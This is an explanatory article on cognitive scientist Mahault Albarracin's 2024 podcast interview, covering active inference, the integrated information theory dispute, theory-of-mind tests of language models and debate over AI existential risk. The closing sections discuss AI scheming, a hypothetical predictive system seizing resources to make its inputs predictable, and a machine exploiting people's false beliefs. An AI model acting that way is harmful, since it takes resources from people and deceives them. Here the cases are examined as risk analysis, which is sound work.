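# Mahault Albarracin on Machine Learning Street Talk

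## The 2024 interview and the theory behind it

Mahault Albarracin is a cognitive scientist who works on active inference, the theory that agents perceive, learn and act to reduce the mismatch between their model of the world and what they observe. In January 2024 she gave an hour-long interview to Machine Learning Street Talk, a podcast about AI, cognitive science, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind. She and Tim Scarfe, who runs the show, talked about consciousness, language models, intelligence, the danger AI might pose to humanity, and what lets groups of agents survive shocks. At the time she was a PhD student in cognitive computing at the University of Quebec in Montreal and director of product for research and development at VERSES, a company trying to build commercial AI on active inference.

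### From sexology to cognitive computing

Albarracin began in the social sciences. She told Andrea Hiott, in *Maps are Their Own Territory with Mahault Albarracin*, that she chose sexology, a mixture of biology, psychology, anthropology and sociology, because she wanted to get at the root of being human, but the courses dealt mostly with transmissible diseases and pregnancy. For her master's degree she studied culture and how it shapes perception. Researchers in that field kept their definitions loose on purpose, to avoid imposing their own frame on the people they studied, and she felt that the resulting descriptions could neither explain much nor predict anything.

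She was learning to program at the same time, for a company she had built to connect patients with sexologists across the country. Her reading led her to predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. She then came to the work of Maxwell Ramstead and Karl Friston, the neuroscientist most closely associated with active inference. She brought in the sociological idea of a social script, a shared expectation about how a kind of situation unfolds, and helped put it in mathematical form.

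Meanwhile, VERSES hired her. According to a short biography that TU Eindhoven (2024) published for a lecture she gave there, she became head of product innovations and research in 2021 and also worked as a research scientist on computational phenomenology, which tries to model the structure of lived experience formally. *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, which she wrote with Hipólito, Friston, Ramstead and others, sets out a framework for AI systems whose decisions people could inspect. By September 2025, when she appeared on No Way Out's *AI's D&C Cycles Accelerate*, a podcast episode about the ideas of the military strategist John Boyd, she had her doctorate and was director of research strategy. The next month, she and David Benrimoh were general chairs of the International Workshop on Active Inference, IWAI (2025), in Montreal.

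Her connection with VERSES seems to have since ended. On 18 June 2026, VERSES (2026) announced that it would stop all AI research and development, citing its limited capital, the state of its product and the time it would need to generate revenue. It also accepted the resignation of Friston, its chief science officer. Two months later, *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) listed only the University of Quebec in Montreal and Sheffield Hallam University as her affiliations.

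### The interview and its record

Machine Learning Street Talk released the 67-minute episode, *Mahault Albarracin*, on 14 January 2024, with the subtitle "Cognitive Science". The show's notes divide it into ten chapters.

| Start | Chapter | Length (min:sec) |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Intro / IIT scandal | 5:54 |
| 5:54 | Gaydar paper / What makes good science | 4:57 |
| 10:51 | Language | 7:25 |
| 18:16 | Intelligence | 10:50 |
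| 29:06 | X-risk | 11:43 |
| 40:49 | Self modelling | 3:07 |
| 43:56 | Anthropomorphisation | 2:45 |
| 46:41 | Mediation and subjectivity | 4:22 |
| 51:03 | Understanding | 5:30 |
| 56:33 | Resiliency | 10:34 |

The interview opens with integrated information theory (IIT), Giulio Tononi's theory that consciousness is the information a system's causal structure holds as a whole, beyond its parts. Other scientists had signed an open letter against it, and by Machine Learning Street Talk's account Albarracin urged caution about declaring whole fields pseudoscientific. She and Scarfe discussed whether language models have a theory of mind, the ability to represent what another agent believes, wants or knows. She disputed the idea of a pure intelligence free of material constraints and stressed how much human cognition depends on social life. The last chapter covers redundancy (spare copies or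 spare capacity) and degeneracy (structurally different components that can do the same job), and ends by comparing collective intelligence with natural ecosystems.

The longest chapter covers existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. The notes give only its title and starting time, not what either speaker argued. Albarracin criticised predictions of AI doom twenty months later, in the No Way Out conversation with different hosts. That is evidence of her views in 2025, but only indirect evidence of what she told Scarfe.

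This is the only episode under her name in Machine Learning Street Talk's listing for the months around it, and no title from October 2024 to November 2026 names her. The show had interviewed Friston, Bert de Vries and Lancelot Da Costa on the same theory shortly before, and Thomas Parr followed. A month earlier, Albarracin had discussed social scripts and AI on another podcast, Active Inference Insights (*Epistemic Communities, Social Scripts, AI*, 2023). The Scarfe interview appears to have no published transcript or response, so the show's own notes are the main written record.

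### How active inference works

Active inference starts from the fact that an agent has no direct access to the state of the world. It receives observations, o, and has to work out which hidden state, s, produced them. It does this with a generative model, a probabilistic model of how hidden states produce observations. The model is a joint probability p(o, s), the product of a prior p(s), how likely each state was before the observation, and a likelihood p(o | s), how likely the observation is in each state.

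A model for an agent that also acts needs more parts. Albarracin and colleagues use the standard set in simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One table, A, links states to observations, and another, B, gives the probability of moving from one state to the next under each action. A third, C, encodes preferences over outcomes, and D holds the agent's initial beliefs. The hidden state is the joint outcome of a round, so there are four possible states: both players cooperate, both defect, only the first defects, or only the second defects. Each agent sees the outcome directly but has to infer what its partner will do next.

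When an observation arrives, Bayes' rule gives the correct new belief, p(s | o) = p(o, s) / p(o). The trouble lies in the denominator, which sums over every state the world could be in, and for a rich model nobody can compute that sum. The agent therefore keeps an approximate belief, q(s), and adjusts it to make a single quantity, the variational free energy, as small as possible:

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)] = KL[q(s) || p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

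E_q means the average over the states, weighted by the agent's current belief. The second form follows from the first because p(o, s) equals p(s | o) times p(o). Its first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's belief is from the correct one. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. The other term, −ln p(o), is the surprise, which is large when the model gave the observation a low probability. Free energy is therefore an upper bound on surprise. The agent can calculate free energy from the first form, which contains only its own belief and model, and by lowering F it moves q towards the correct belief without having to compute it directly.

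A small example shows the numbers at work. Suppose a person indoors wonders whether it is raining and thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, at 0.5 each. A passer-by appears in a raincoat, which the person's model gives a probability of 0.8 in rain and 0.2 in dry weather. The joint probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, so p(o) is 0.5 and the surprise is −ln 0.5, about 0.69 nats (the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). If the person ignores the raincoat and keeps the old belief, then

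F = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.92

If the person moves to 0.8 for rain and 0.2 for dry, as Bayes' rule requires, then

F = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.69

which is the surprise itself, the lowest value any belief can reach here. Overshooting costs something too: a belief of 0.95 in rain gives about 0.79.

The same quantity can also be written as KL[q(s) || p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o | s)]. The first term, which researchers call complexity, measures how far the belief has moved from the prior, and the second measures how badly the belief accounts for the observation. In the example, keeping the old belief gives a complexity of zero and a poor fit of 0.92. The Bayesian update raises complexity to 0.19 but lowers the poor fit to 0.50. Minimising free energy therefore changes the belief only as long as the fit improves by more than complexity rises. Albarracin expressed a similar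 idea on No Way Out, crediting Friston, when she said that a correct model is probably a very simple one, though she was talking about the size of AI models and the complexity term here concerns beliefs about a single state.

Perception can do no more than this. With the belief at its best, 0.69 nats of surprise remain, and only a different observation could change that, which is where action comes in. Since the agent has not yet made the observations that a plan would bring, it scores each plan, π, by its expected free energy:

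G(π) = −E[ln p(o | C)] − E[KL[q(s | o, π) || q(s | π)]]

The first term is low when the plan is expected to lead to outcomes the agent prefers. The second subtracts the information the agent expects to gain, measured by how far the new observations would shift its beliefs. The agent is more likely to choose plans with a lower G, and a precision parameter controls how strongly it favors the plan with the lowest G.

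Suppose the person in the example, before any raincoat has appeared, can either watch the street for a passer-by or go on reading. Watching brings an expected gain of 0.19 nats and reading brings none, so the person watches unless they prefer reading by more than 0.19 nats. A second passer-by would add only about 0.13 nats, because the first has already removed some of the doubt. The agent therefore explores less as it learns. On a later episode of Machine Learning Street Talk, Sanjeev Namjoshi, a co-author of the 2026 empathy paper, presented this built-in curiosity as an advantage over reinforcement learning, the method of training systems by reward, but granted that active inference still faces computational difficulties. *Active Inference for Micro-Gesture Recognition* (2026) applies the idea, using expected free energy to guide which moments of a video the system samples.

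F penalizes moving a belief away from the prior, whereas G rewards an expected movement of belief. These are compatible because F concerns an observation already made and G concerns observations still to come. But despite their shared name, G does not follow from simply applying F to future observations. Researchers are still studying what kind of inference an agent performs when it plans this way, as in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026).

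### Does the principle explain anything?

Active inference is a theory about agents. It rests on a broader claim, the free energy principle, which says that any system that persists can be described as if it minimised variational free energy. In his Machine Learning Street Talk interview, Da Costa described his work as an effort to prove the principle from basic assumptions about agents interacting with an environment. An obvious objection is that if the principle holds for everything that lasts, from bacteria to companies, then no observation could count against it, and it is hard to see what it explains about any one of them.

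Wolfgang Stegemann criticises the theory in a reader's comment on *AI and Agency*, an interview with Friston on the philosophy blog Brains. He argues that it is circular to claim organisms survive because they minimise free energy, since the principle defines minimising free energy in terms of survival. He adds that words such as "energy" and "entropy" make the theory sound more like physics than it is, and that it takes goals for granted without explaining where they come from. The objection about vocabulary is the weakest, because Friston acknowledges that variational free energy is not physical energy. The objection about goals is harder to answer. Researchers usually write the models' preferences in by hand, and Albarracin and colleagues state that they set their agents' degree of concern for others externally.

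Friston responds to the main charge, as Stegemann reports it, by accepting that the principle is unfalsifiable and comparing it to Hamilton's principle of stationary action in physics. Hamilton's principle predicts nothing about a pendulum until someone writes down the pendulum's energies, and the resulting prediction can turn out wrong. On this view, the free energy principle is likewise a recipe for building models, and experiments test the models. Stegemann calls the distinction a deflection. That seems too harsh, since scientists routinely use unfalsifiable frameworks, but the comparison does set a high standard. Physicists trust Hamilton's principle because it has predicted an enormous range of phenomena from a few compact formulas, and active inference does not yet have a comparable record.

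It is also more flexible. Suppose the person at the window sees the raincoat and walks out without an umbrella. A modeller can explain this equally well with a strong prior belief in dry weather or a mild dislike of getting wet. If both can vary, nearly any choice minimises some free energy. To test the theory, researchers have to fix the model before the data arrive and compare its predictions with those of a rival theory. Some work could allow such a test. Active Inference Institute's *June 2026 Newsletter* (2026) reports a paper in *Nature Communications* from Waymo, the self-driving car company, on active inference as a model of how human drivers avoid collisions. Researchers can measure when drivers brake and swerve, and those measurements could show that such a model is wrong.

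A model may succeed without depending much on the free energy principle. The agents in the 2026 empathy paper have the usual table of preferences, but the module that selects their actions uses the game's payoffs instead of this table. A game theorist who thought the principle was empty could therefore accept nearly all of the paper's results.

Albarracin has reason to take the complaint seriously, because she once made a similar one about the social sciences. She said on No Way Out that she was frustrated that they described events after the fact but could not predict them. The free energy principle taken alone has the same defect, and any remedy must come from particular models, such as her formal treatment of social scripts. She has acknowledged that these models are incomplete, and told Hiott that they still lack a way to get from one scale to another, from individuals to the institutions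 and cultures they make up.

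## Judging claims about minds

Friston reportedly accepts that the free energy principle is unfalsifiable, so if being unfalsifiable made a theory pseudoscience, that would count against Albarracin's own field. The dispute over IIT that opened her interview raised the same issue. She urged caution about calling whole fields pseudoscientific, but it is unclear from the show's notes whether she thought IIT was true.

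She had heard a similar charge against the subjects she first studied. She told Hiott that she had met people who would not count the humanities as science.

### Integrated information theory

Tononi starts with experience, whereas most scientists who study consciousness start with the brain and look for activity that accompanies experience. He and his colleagues list six properties that they take every experience to have: it exists, exists for itself, is specific, is a unified whole, has definite limits, and has structure. They then work out what a physical system would need in order to have matching properties. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) summarises the resulting mathematical procedure, which is meant to apply to any system.

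The procedure takes the information that a patch of matter's present state carries about its states one step earlier and one step later, and removes whatever the parts carry separately. What remains is the patch's system integrated information, φ_s. According to IIT, a patch is conscious if its φ_s is higher than that of every other patch that overlaps it. Another quantity, Φ, measures how conscious the patch is, and the pattern of relations among its parts determines what the experience is like, such as the way a visual scene seems spread out in space.

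Two switches illustrate the idea, though the real formula is more complicated. Each switch is on or off, and at every step each takes the state the other had. Someone who knows the present state of both can predict their next states exactly, which is two bits of information. Someone who knows the state of only one switch has no information about that switch's next state, so both bits belong to the pair. If each switch instead keeps its own state, there are still two bits, but each switch supplies one of them and the pair adds no information beyond its parts. The pair as a whole is a candidate for consciousness only in the first case.

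The theory has inspired a useful measure, the perturbational complexity index. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into a person's brain and score how varied the electrical response is. The score is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakeful rest, and doctors use it to assess patients with brain injuries. But as Barrett and colleagues point out, these results fit rival theories too. The results also fit a "weak" IIT, on which integration accompanies consciousness in certain settings. "Strong" IIT identifies consciousness with the theory's quantities everywhere, and there is much less evidence for it. Φ depends on how one divides a system into components, how long a time step is and what counts as a component's state. It is not well defined for real matter, and nobody has computed it for a real physical system, only stand-ins for it.

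### The open letter

In June 2023, researchers presented the first results of an experiment that compared IIT with a rival theory. The neuroscientist Megan Peters was angry that journalists then called IIT "leading" or "well-established" and ignored dozens of other theories, according to the Swedish magazine Forskning & Framsteg. Her former mentor, Hakwan Lau, began drafting a protest letter, which 124 scholars signed that September. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* lists several philosophers among the signatories, including Patricia Churchland, Peter Carruthers and Daniel Dennett.

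The signatories argued that the experiment had not tested the fundamental parts of IIT and called the theory pseudoscience. They also warned that public belief in it would affect the treatment of coma patients, the regulation of AI, research on animals and the abortion debate. The philosopher Tim Bayne, who has criticised IIT himself, replied in an article carried by Medical Xpress (2023) that it was undoubtedly a leading theory. The possible consequences are a reason to report the theory carefully, but they don't affect whether it is scientific.

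The problem of testing is more serious. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) describes a recurrent network, in which signals loop back, and a feedforward "twin", in which they travel only one way. The two give the same output for every input, but on IIT the first may have some integrated information while the second has none. Experimenters judge whether a subject is conscious from what it says or does, so no such experiment could show that IIT is right about the pair. A defender can answer that scientists should first test the theory on humans, whose reports they have reason to trust, and then extend it to other systems. That is reasonable, but the extension to machines would rest on the theory alone.

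Other scholars thought the letter went too far. Johannes Fahrenfort, a researcher in Amsterdam, told the journalist Clare Wilson that IIT had little empirical support but that this did not make it pseudoscience. The philosopher James Ladyman considered IIT a serious attempt to understand consciousness, not comparable to astrology or homeopathy. David Chalmers, quoted by ScienceAlert, compared the pseudoscience label to a nuclear bomb dropped on a regional dispute, with damage to the field far beyond IIT. His worry is the closest to Albarracin's reported caution, although the signatories were attacking one theory and many of them worked in the field.

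Looking at how a theory's supporters respond when a test goes against them can help in judging whether it is pseudoscience, though no single definition of the term would settle that question. The full results of the experiment were an opportunity to see how supporters would respond.

### What the experiment found

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested IIT against global neuronal workspace theory in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree beforehand on what each theory predicts and what would count as failure. In workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, has a central role. IIT's supporters expect consciousness to depend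 mainly on the back of the cortex.

The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, which stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and faced in different directions. They watched for a few target images, which let the researchers separate the effects of seeing a picture from those of doing the task. Functional MRI tracked blood flow in 120 participants, and magnetoencephalography measured the brain's magnetic fields in 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. Teams with no stake in either theory did the research.

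| Question | Prediction from IIT | Prediction from workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | Best at the back; prefrontal data add nothing | In prefrontal cortex too | Both regions revealed face or object. The back revealed which way a face pointed; prefrontal cortex showed a trace at most. Prefrontal data added nothing |
| How does the brain maintain an image? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | Prefrontal bursts when the image appears and disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked duration; none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts |
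| Which areas synchronise? | Early and later visual areas, throughout | Visual areas and prefrontal cortex, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither; an exploratory one found brief links of both kinds |

Workspace theory did badly on the second question. Insensitive equipment is unlikely to explain the missing burst, because prefrontal electrodes responded strongly when the same images appeared. IIT passed, but the criterion was lenient, since success with any one feature of the image was enough. Information about which way a face pointed faded from the back of the brain after half a second, even while the face was still on the screen.

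The third result was the most damaging to IIT. Its supporters replied that the electrodes might have missed the synchrony, or that it might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted. The first reply has some force, because only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex. But Chis-Ciure (2026), in *No Support Beyond Reach*, warns that supporters who reply this way can end up crediting successes to the whole theory while blaming failures on the equipment or the details.

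If finding synchrony would support IIT's core, then by elementary probability, failing to find it must count against the core. Suppose synchrony has an 80% chance of appearing if the core is right and a 40% chance if a rival is right. Finding it would favour IIT by two to one. Failing to find it would favour the rival by three to one, because the chances of its not appearing are 20% and 60%. A supporter could deny that this failure counts against the core by saying that the core makes no difference to whether synchrony appears in such data. But then the two chances would be equal, and finding synchrony would not have supported the core either.

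Chis-Ciure concludes that a successful prediction supports only the parts of a theory that a failed one would have counted against. The experiment tested where and when brain activity accompanies consciousness, but it did not test Φ. IIT's successes therefore support only its claims about the back of the cortex. Even that support is not exclusive to IIT. Joel Snyder, a psychologist who sided with the letter, told The New York Times (2025) that other theories could have generated the same predictions.

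But the experiment also weakens the charge of pseudoscience. Tononi and other leading supporters of IIT committed in advance to a prediction that could fail, and when it did, they co-authored the paper that reported the failure.

Meanwhile, the critics had published a longer version of their case in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied there, in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness*, that IIT explains consciousness in "objective, testable terms". They saw the attack as a sign of a crisis in computational functionalism, the view that consciousness consists in carrying out the right computations. It is hard to accept that the core of IIT is testable when nobody has computed the theory's main quantity. In the same journal, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025), in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, critically assessed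 the accusation and looked for lessons for the field. Anil Seth had said in 2023 that the letter did not justify its accusation, and he later helped Barrett write the assessment of IIT's faults.

That combination seems right. IIT is a scientific theory with an untested core, and one can say so without calling it pseudoscience. Researchers are still testing it. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out experiments on mice and non-human primates. Another collaboration is testing IIT against active inference and a third theory. Tononi and Friston both co-wrote its review, *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025). Albarracin's own approach is therefore subject to the same kind of test.

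The "gaydar paper" in the title of the interview's second chapter has not been identified, but the most likely candidate is a study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski. According to Sandelson (2018), their program could tell which of two people in dating-site photographs was gay 81% of the time for men and 74% for women.

That chapter also dealt with what makes good science. Albarracin's own words on the subject come from her conversation with Hiott. She said correlation is easy to establish but causality is tough, so scientists remove as much noise as they can to isolate one cause. She called the usual notion of objectivity flawed, because two people looking at a rock see it from different places. People get round this by comparing their experiences and keeping the regularities they share. An adversarial collaboration does something similar with scientists who hold different theories about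 the same brain.

### Theory of mind in language models

Psychologists often test for theory of mind with a false-belief task. For example, Maya leaves her keys in a drawer and goes out, and her brother moves them to a coat pocket. The psychologist then asks where Maya will look first. The right answer is the drawer, and working it out requires separating what Maya believes from where the keys are. A harder question is where the brother thinks Maya will look.

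Kosinski reported early on that language models could solve such tasks. In *The Autistics and the Machines*, LaCroix (2026) quotes him as saying that the results signalled more socially skilled AI "regardless of how we interpret these outcomes". Strachan, Albergo and colleagues then compared models with people on a wider set of tests in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. PsyPost reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 often matched or beat the human participants on false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but had trouble recognising a faux pas.

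In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) went on to test stacked beliefs, such as "I think that you believe that she knows". They wrote new questions by hand, gave them to five models and recruited adults for comparison. GPT-4 reached the adult level and Google's Flan-PaLM came close. Both models are now several generations old, so current systems can probably do better.

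Higher scores alone would not end the argument. Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman, in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), trace much of the disagreement to two standards. Some researchers ask whether a model behaves as a person would, and others ask whether it computes its answers by a process similar to a person's. Scores can also be too high or too low. Companies may train a model on published test items, which raises its score without changing how it works. Trick questions can make a model look worse than it is. If Maya's drawer is made of glass, a wrong answer may come from a failure to reason about glass rather than about Maya's beliefs.

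Dennett's intentional stance bears on the first standard. Someone who takes this stance predicts what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. A chess player who thinks "it wants my queen" can often predict a program's next move without knowing anything about its code. Dennett thought there is little more to having beliefs than being reliably predictable in this way across many situations. Philosophers who disagree think a belief must be a particular kind of state inside the system, so successful prediction is only evidence of belief.

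One imaginary program has stored the answers to thousands of stories about moved objects. Another records where the keys are and, separately, where Maya last saw them. Both pass the standard test, and a researcher using the intentional stance could predict both equally well. A sufficiently unfamiliar story could tell them apart. A better test would be to change the second program's record of where Maya saw the keys, leave its record of where they are alone, and check whether its answer changed to match. Albarracin's simulated agents explicitly include an estimate of a partner's next move, but in a language model researchers have to find any such record first.

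Theory of mind is therefore easier to investigate than consciousness as IIT describes it. A program that tracks beliefs should eventually give different answers from one that recalls stories, while the twin networks behave identically in every situation.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines two common arguments against attributing mental states to chatbots. The first is that chatbots fail on slightly altered problems. This is good evidence against a fully general ability, but people also make odd mistakes about other minds, and nobody concludes that people lack a theory of mind. The second is that a model's training explains its answers without reference to beliefs. But knowing how a model was trained doesn't settle what it now does. Training to predict text might produce a system that tracks what characters believe, because this helps predict what they will say.

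Theory of mind in the predictive sense has practical consequences, because a system that can work out what someone wrongly believes can correct the mistake or exploit it. Whether the system also feels anything is a separate question. Kosinski called theory of mind fundamental to human empathy and consciousness, but a machine may have it without the other two. Anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to things that are not human, does most harm when someone concludes from a chatbot's skill at describing sadness that it is sad.

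Albarracin and Scarfe discussed whether language models have a theory of mind and the implications of saying they do, but Machine Learning Street Talk does not give her answer. She told Hiott that she thinks people can temporarily take up another's perspective because they have lived through many situations and can abstract from them. She also said that how matter gives rise to a representation was "not yet a fully solved question", and that mathematics alone would not be enough to answer it.

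## Intelligence, agency and existential risk

Albarracin's remark about the limits of mathematics fits with her argument in the interview against a pure intelligence free of material constraints, and with her emphasis on social life. *The Myth of Pure Intelligence*, from her employer VERSES, summarises a discussion with her on the same topics.

The claim matters for existential risk because, in many accounts of AI catastrophe, a machine repeatedly improves its own intelligence until nobody can stop it. That might be impossible if intelligence always depends on matter, bodies and other minds.

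### The case against pure intelligence

On Machine Learning Street Talk, Albarracin gives her conclusion but not her reasons. The fullest statement of the reasoning is in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022), a VERSES white paper she co-wrote. The argument starts from physics. Anything that thinks is physical, and by Landauer's principle erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so changing one's mind always uses energy.

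A thing lasts only while it maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings, which requires it to predict what will reach it from outside. The white paper defines intelligence as the capacity to gather evidence for a generative model of the world one senses, so an intelligence always has a particular point of view. Albarracin made a similar point on No Way Out, saying that animals don't need to perceive every pixel, only what matters to their survival at their own scale, and that their bodies determine much of that in advance.

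The next part of the argument is about other agents, which make up most of what lies outside an agent's boundary. They model that agent in turn, and so intelligence "never arises singly". A fish can sense light only where it is, but a school can detect how the light changes over a wide area. Among people, language holds far more knowledge than anyone could gather alone. Albarracin gave Hiott the example of her pink shirt. Most people in North America see it as feminine because a shared history has shaped how they perceive it, though nothing in the cloth makes it so.

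The step from physics is sound. The step about perspective is true but weak, because almost everything has a boundary. Friston and his co-authors grant that even a rock's interior tracks its surroundings in a sense. The social step confuses needing other people to develop intelligence with needing them to use it. Children need other people to learn a language, but a castaway who already knows one can go on thinking alone. Human intelligence develops through society, but that doesn't mean every intelligence must.

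### Which conclusions Albarracin draws

Someone who accepts all this could conclude that intelligence requires physical resources, that it must be embodied or social, or that runaway AI is unlikely. These conclusions are very different, and the evidence for the last is by far the weakest.

Albarracin accepts that intelligence requires physical resources. In their white paper, she and her co-authors call physical implementation "the ultimate constraint" on engineered intelligence. They use this point to advise engineers and do not derive a maximum level of intelligence from it. Because larger changes of belief take more energy, they recommend AI that learns from less data with simpler models.

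She also thinks intelligence must be embodied, but she defines embodiment broadly. On No Way Out, she said future agents might live in robots or small devices, or might simply have a Markov blanket, the statistical boundary through which a system's inside and outside affect each other. A program that receives inputs and sends outputs has a Markov blanket. On the social side, she tends to agree with the biologist Michael Levin that intelligence lies in the relationships between things.

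Albarracin thinks people overestimate the danger of runaway AI, but for reasons other than material limits. There is no record of her concluding that such limits make it unlikely. The white paper predicts superintelligence in the form of a network of people and machines, and gives a time frame of eight years.

### Do physical limits make AI safe?

Landauer's minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature, so the 20 watts that power a human brain could in theory erase roughly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. The brain's neurons send each other 10¹⁵ signals a second at a generous estimate, which is several million times fewer. The comparison is crude, since a signal is not the same as an erased bit, but it suggests that the physical limits are far above human ability. Machines can also use more than 20 watts, and a one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains.

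Material constraints could still limit how fast an AI advances. An AI that designs a better chip has to wait for a factory to make it, and an AI with a new theory in biology has to wait for cells to grow. These delays are a good reason to doubt that a machine could go from ordinary to unstoppable in an afternoon, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could happen over several years.

The social requirement offers even less protection, because language models have already had a huge amount of social input from text that millions of people wrote. That text makes up much of the shared store of knowledge that the white paper describes. Albarracin told Hiott that the models had absorbed the regularities of language without the causal layer that lets someone understand why one thing leads to another. In September 2025 she was still complaining that ChatGPT could not calculate. Those judgments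 are now badly out of date. By late 2026, AI agents were finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics. Even if these systems lack a body or a society in some important sense, they have acquired the abilities that people worry about.

According to Poggio Lab at MIT, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, argues in *What Is Intelligence?* that intelligence is substrate-independent. This is partly compatible with Albarracin's view, even though the two sound opposed. Intelligence may need some physical system without needing neurons.

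Friston has suggested a different kind of limit, on physical size. He proposed that intelligence does not seem to exist among atoms or at the scale of planets and solar systems, but thrives in between. The subtitle of Machine Learning Street Talk's *Karl Friston* (2025) is "Why Intelligence Can't Get Too Large", though the show's notes say only that there "might be" a Goldilocks zone. A data centre is well inside that zone. Friston is the first author of the white paper, and its closing hope for a "planetary-scale, distributed super-intelligence" fits awkwardly with this proposal.

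One of Albarracin's co-authors on the white paper comes much closer to drawing a conclusion about AI safety from the physical makeup of computers. In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) holds that real desires require "mortal" computation, in which the software cannot be separated from the hardware and dies with it. In living things, random physical fluctuations help to generate action. A digital computer suppresses them so that its code runs exactly. Kiefer infers a tension between scaling up digital machines, whose learned knowledge is easy to copy, and giving them sophisticated agency. On this view, today's AI is unlikely to become a successful schemer on its own.

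Even if Kiefer is right about desire, a machine may be dangerous without it. Kiefer describes a system whose only task is to predict its next input, and which might in theory seize resources to make its inputs easy to predict. People would lose those resources even though the system wanted nothing in Kiefer's sense. A footnote to the example adds, "In polite circles, this is called 'active inference'." The joke is apt because active inference describes agents that act to make the world more predictable. Kiefer's argument also implies that active inference software on ordinary computers would be no more capable of real motivation than a language model.

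### Albarracin's view of AI doom

Albarracin's views on existential risk are clearest in the No Way Out conversation. She granted that people who fear AI doom "have a point", because even a small chance of a great enough disaster deserves attention. She said anyone facing a 0.1% chance of death would stop to think. She also granted that a single very powerful AI might be able to kill everyone if it decided to. But she thinks people who fear doom overestimate its probability because they project their own assumptions onto the machine.

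She traced those assumptions to money and power. She said the defence establishment, which doesn't tend to think in terms of love, funded much of the theory. Many of the people who get funding, she said, want to acquire capital, a desire she linked to colonialism and hierarchy. This may be partly true as history, but where a fear came from doesn't show whether it is justified. Epidemiologists who work for an army can still be right about a virus. Kiefer's input predictor also shows that the fear doesn't depend on picturing AI as a conqueror.

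A more substantial reason is that she expects large-scale intelligence to be distributed across many local systems connected by shared ideas, not concentrated in "one monolithic super being". In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026), the computer scientist Michael I. Jordan also objects to the focus on superintelligence. If they are right, no single machine would have to be stopped. But many agents together can do harm that none of them would do alone, a problem Albarracin herself raised in the same conversation as her prediction. She said researchers may be able to predict what each agent will do and still miss the effects that emerge when agents work together.

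Her most original argument is that curiosity might make active inference agents less inclined to do harm than a system that only maximises a reward. Such agents seek information, and destroying part of the world removes the chance to learn about it. "You don't gain a better model if the world is over," she said. She was right to put this cautiously. An active inference agent explores less as it learns, so it has less and less reason to protect what it already understands. Some knowledge also comes from breaking things, as when a curious child takes a watch apart and may ruin it.

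The hosts also asked whether someone could weaponise this kind of AI. She answered that people can weaponise anything, including a fork, and that AI weapons already exist, so hers would be no worse. That may be so, but then an active inference agent is only as safe as the preferences its owner gives it.

### Agency and self-modelling

Albarracin uses "agent" broadly. On No Way Out, she applied the word to anything that has a boundary and can take actions. The neuroscientist Jeff Beck goes further in Machine Learning Street Talk's *VAEs Are Energy-Based Models?* (2026), arguing that agents and rocks have the same mathematical structure, since both turn inputs into outputs. In practice, they differ in how they do this. Albarracin gave Hiott the example of a rock, which moves when someone kicks it but does not seem to control where it goes next.

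An active inference agent controls where it goes by using expected free energy to compare the futures it predicts for its plans, and it repeats the comparison after each observation. The white paper distinguishes between asking what will happen after an action and asking what one will then know. For example, a doctor orders a blood test because she expects the result to change her beliefs and lead her to choose a better treatment.

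In an interview for VERSES, Friston said that large language models lack the "authentic agency" he hopes to build, the kind that can act upon the world. Developers have since narrowed that gap by connecting language models to tools, so that a model can act, receive the result and try something else. An observer can see such a system act, but it is much harder to tell whether it compares predicted futures first. An active inference agent, by contrast, keeps an explicit list of its plans and their scores.

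Self-modelling applies the same machinery to the agent's own states. In their 2023 proposal for explainable AI, Albarracin and colleagues compare this to looking through a window. People looking at a tree through a clean window don't normally notice the glass, just as they don't normally notice that they are seeing. In introspection, they notice the seeing itself. A system can do something similar if one part of it takes another part's conclusions as data and draws inferences about them.

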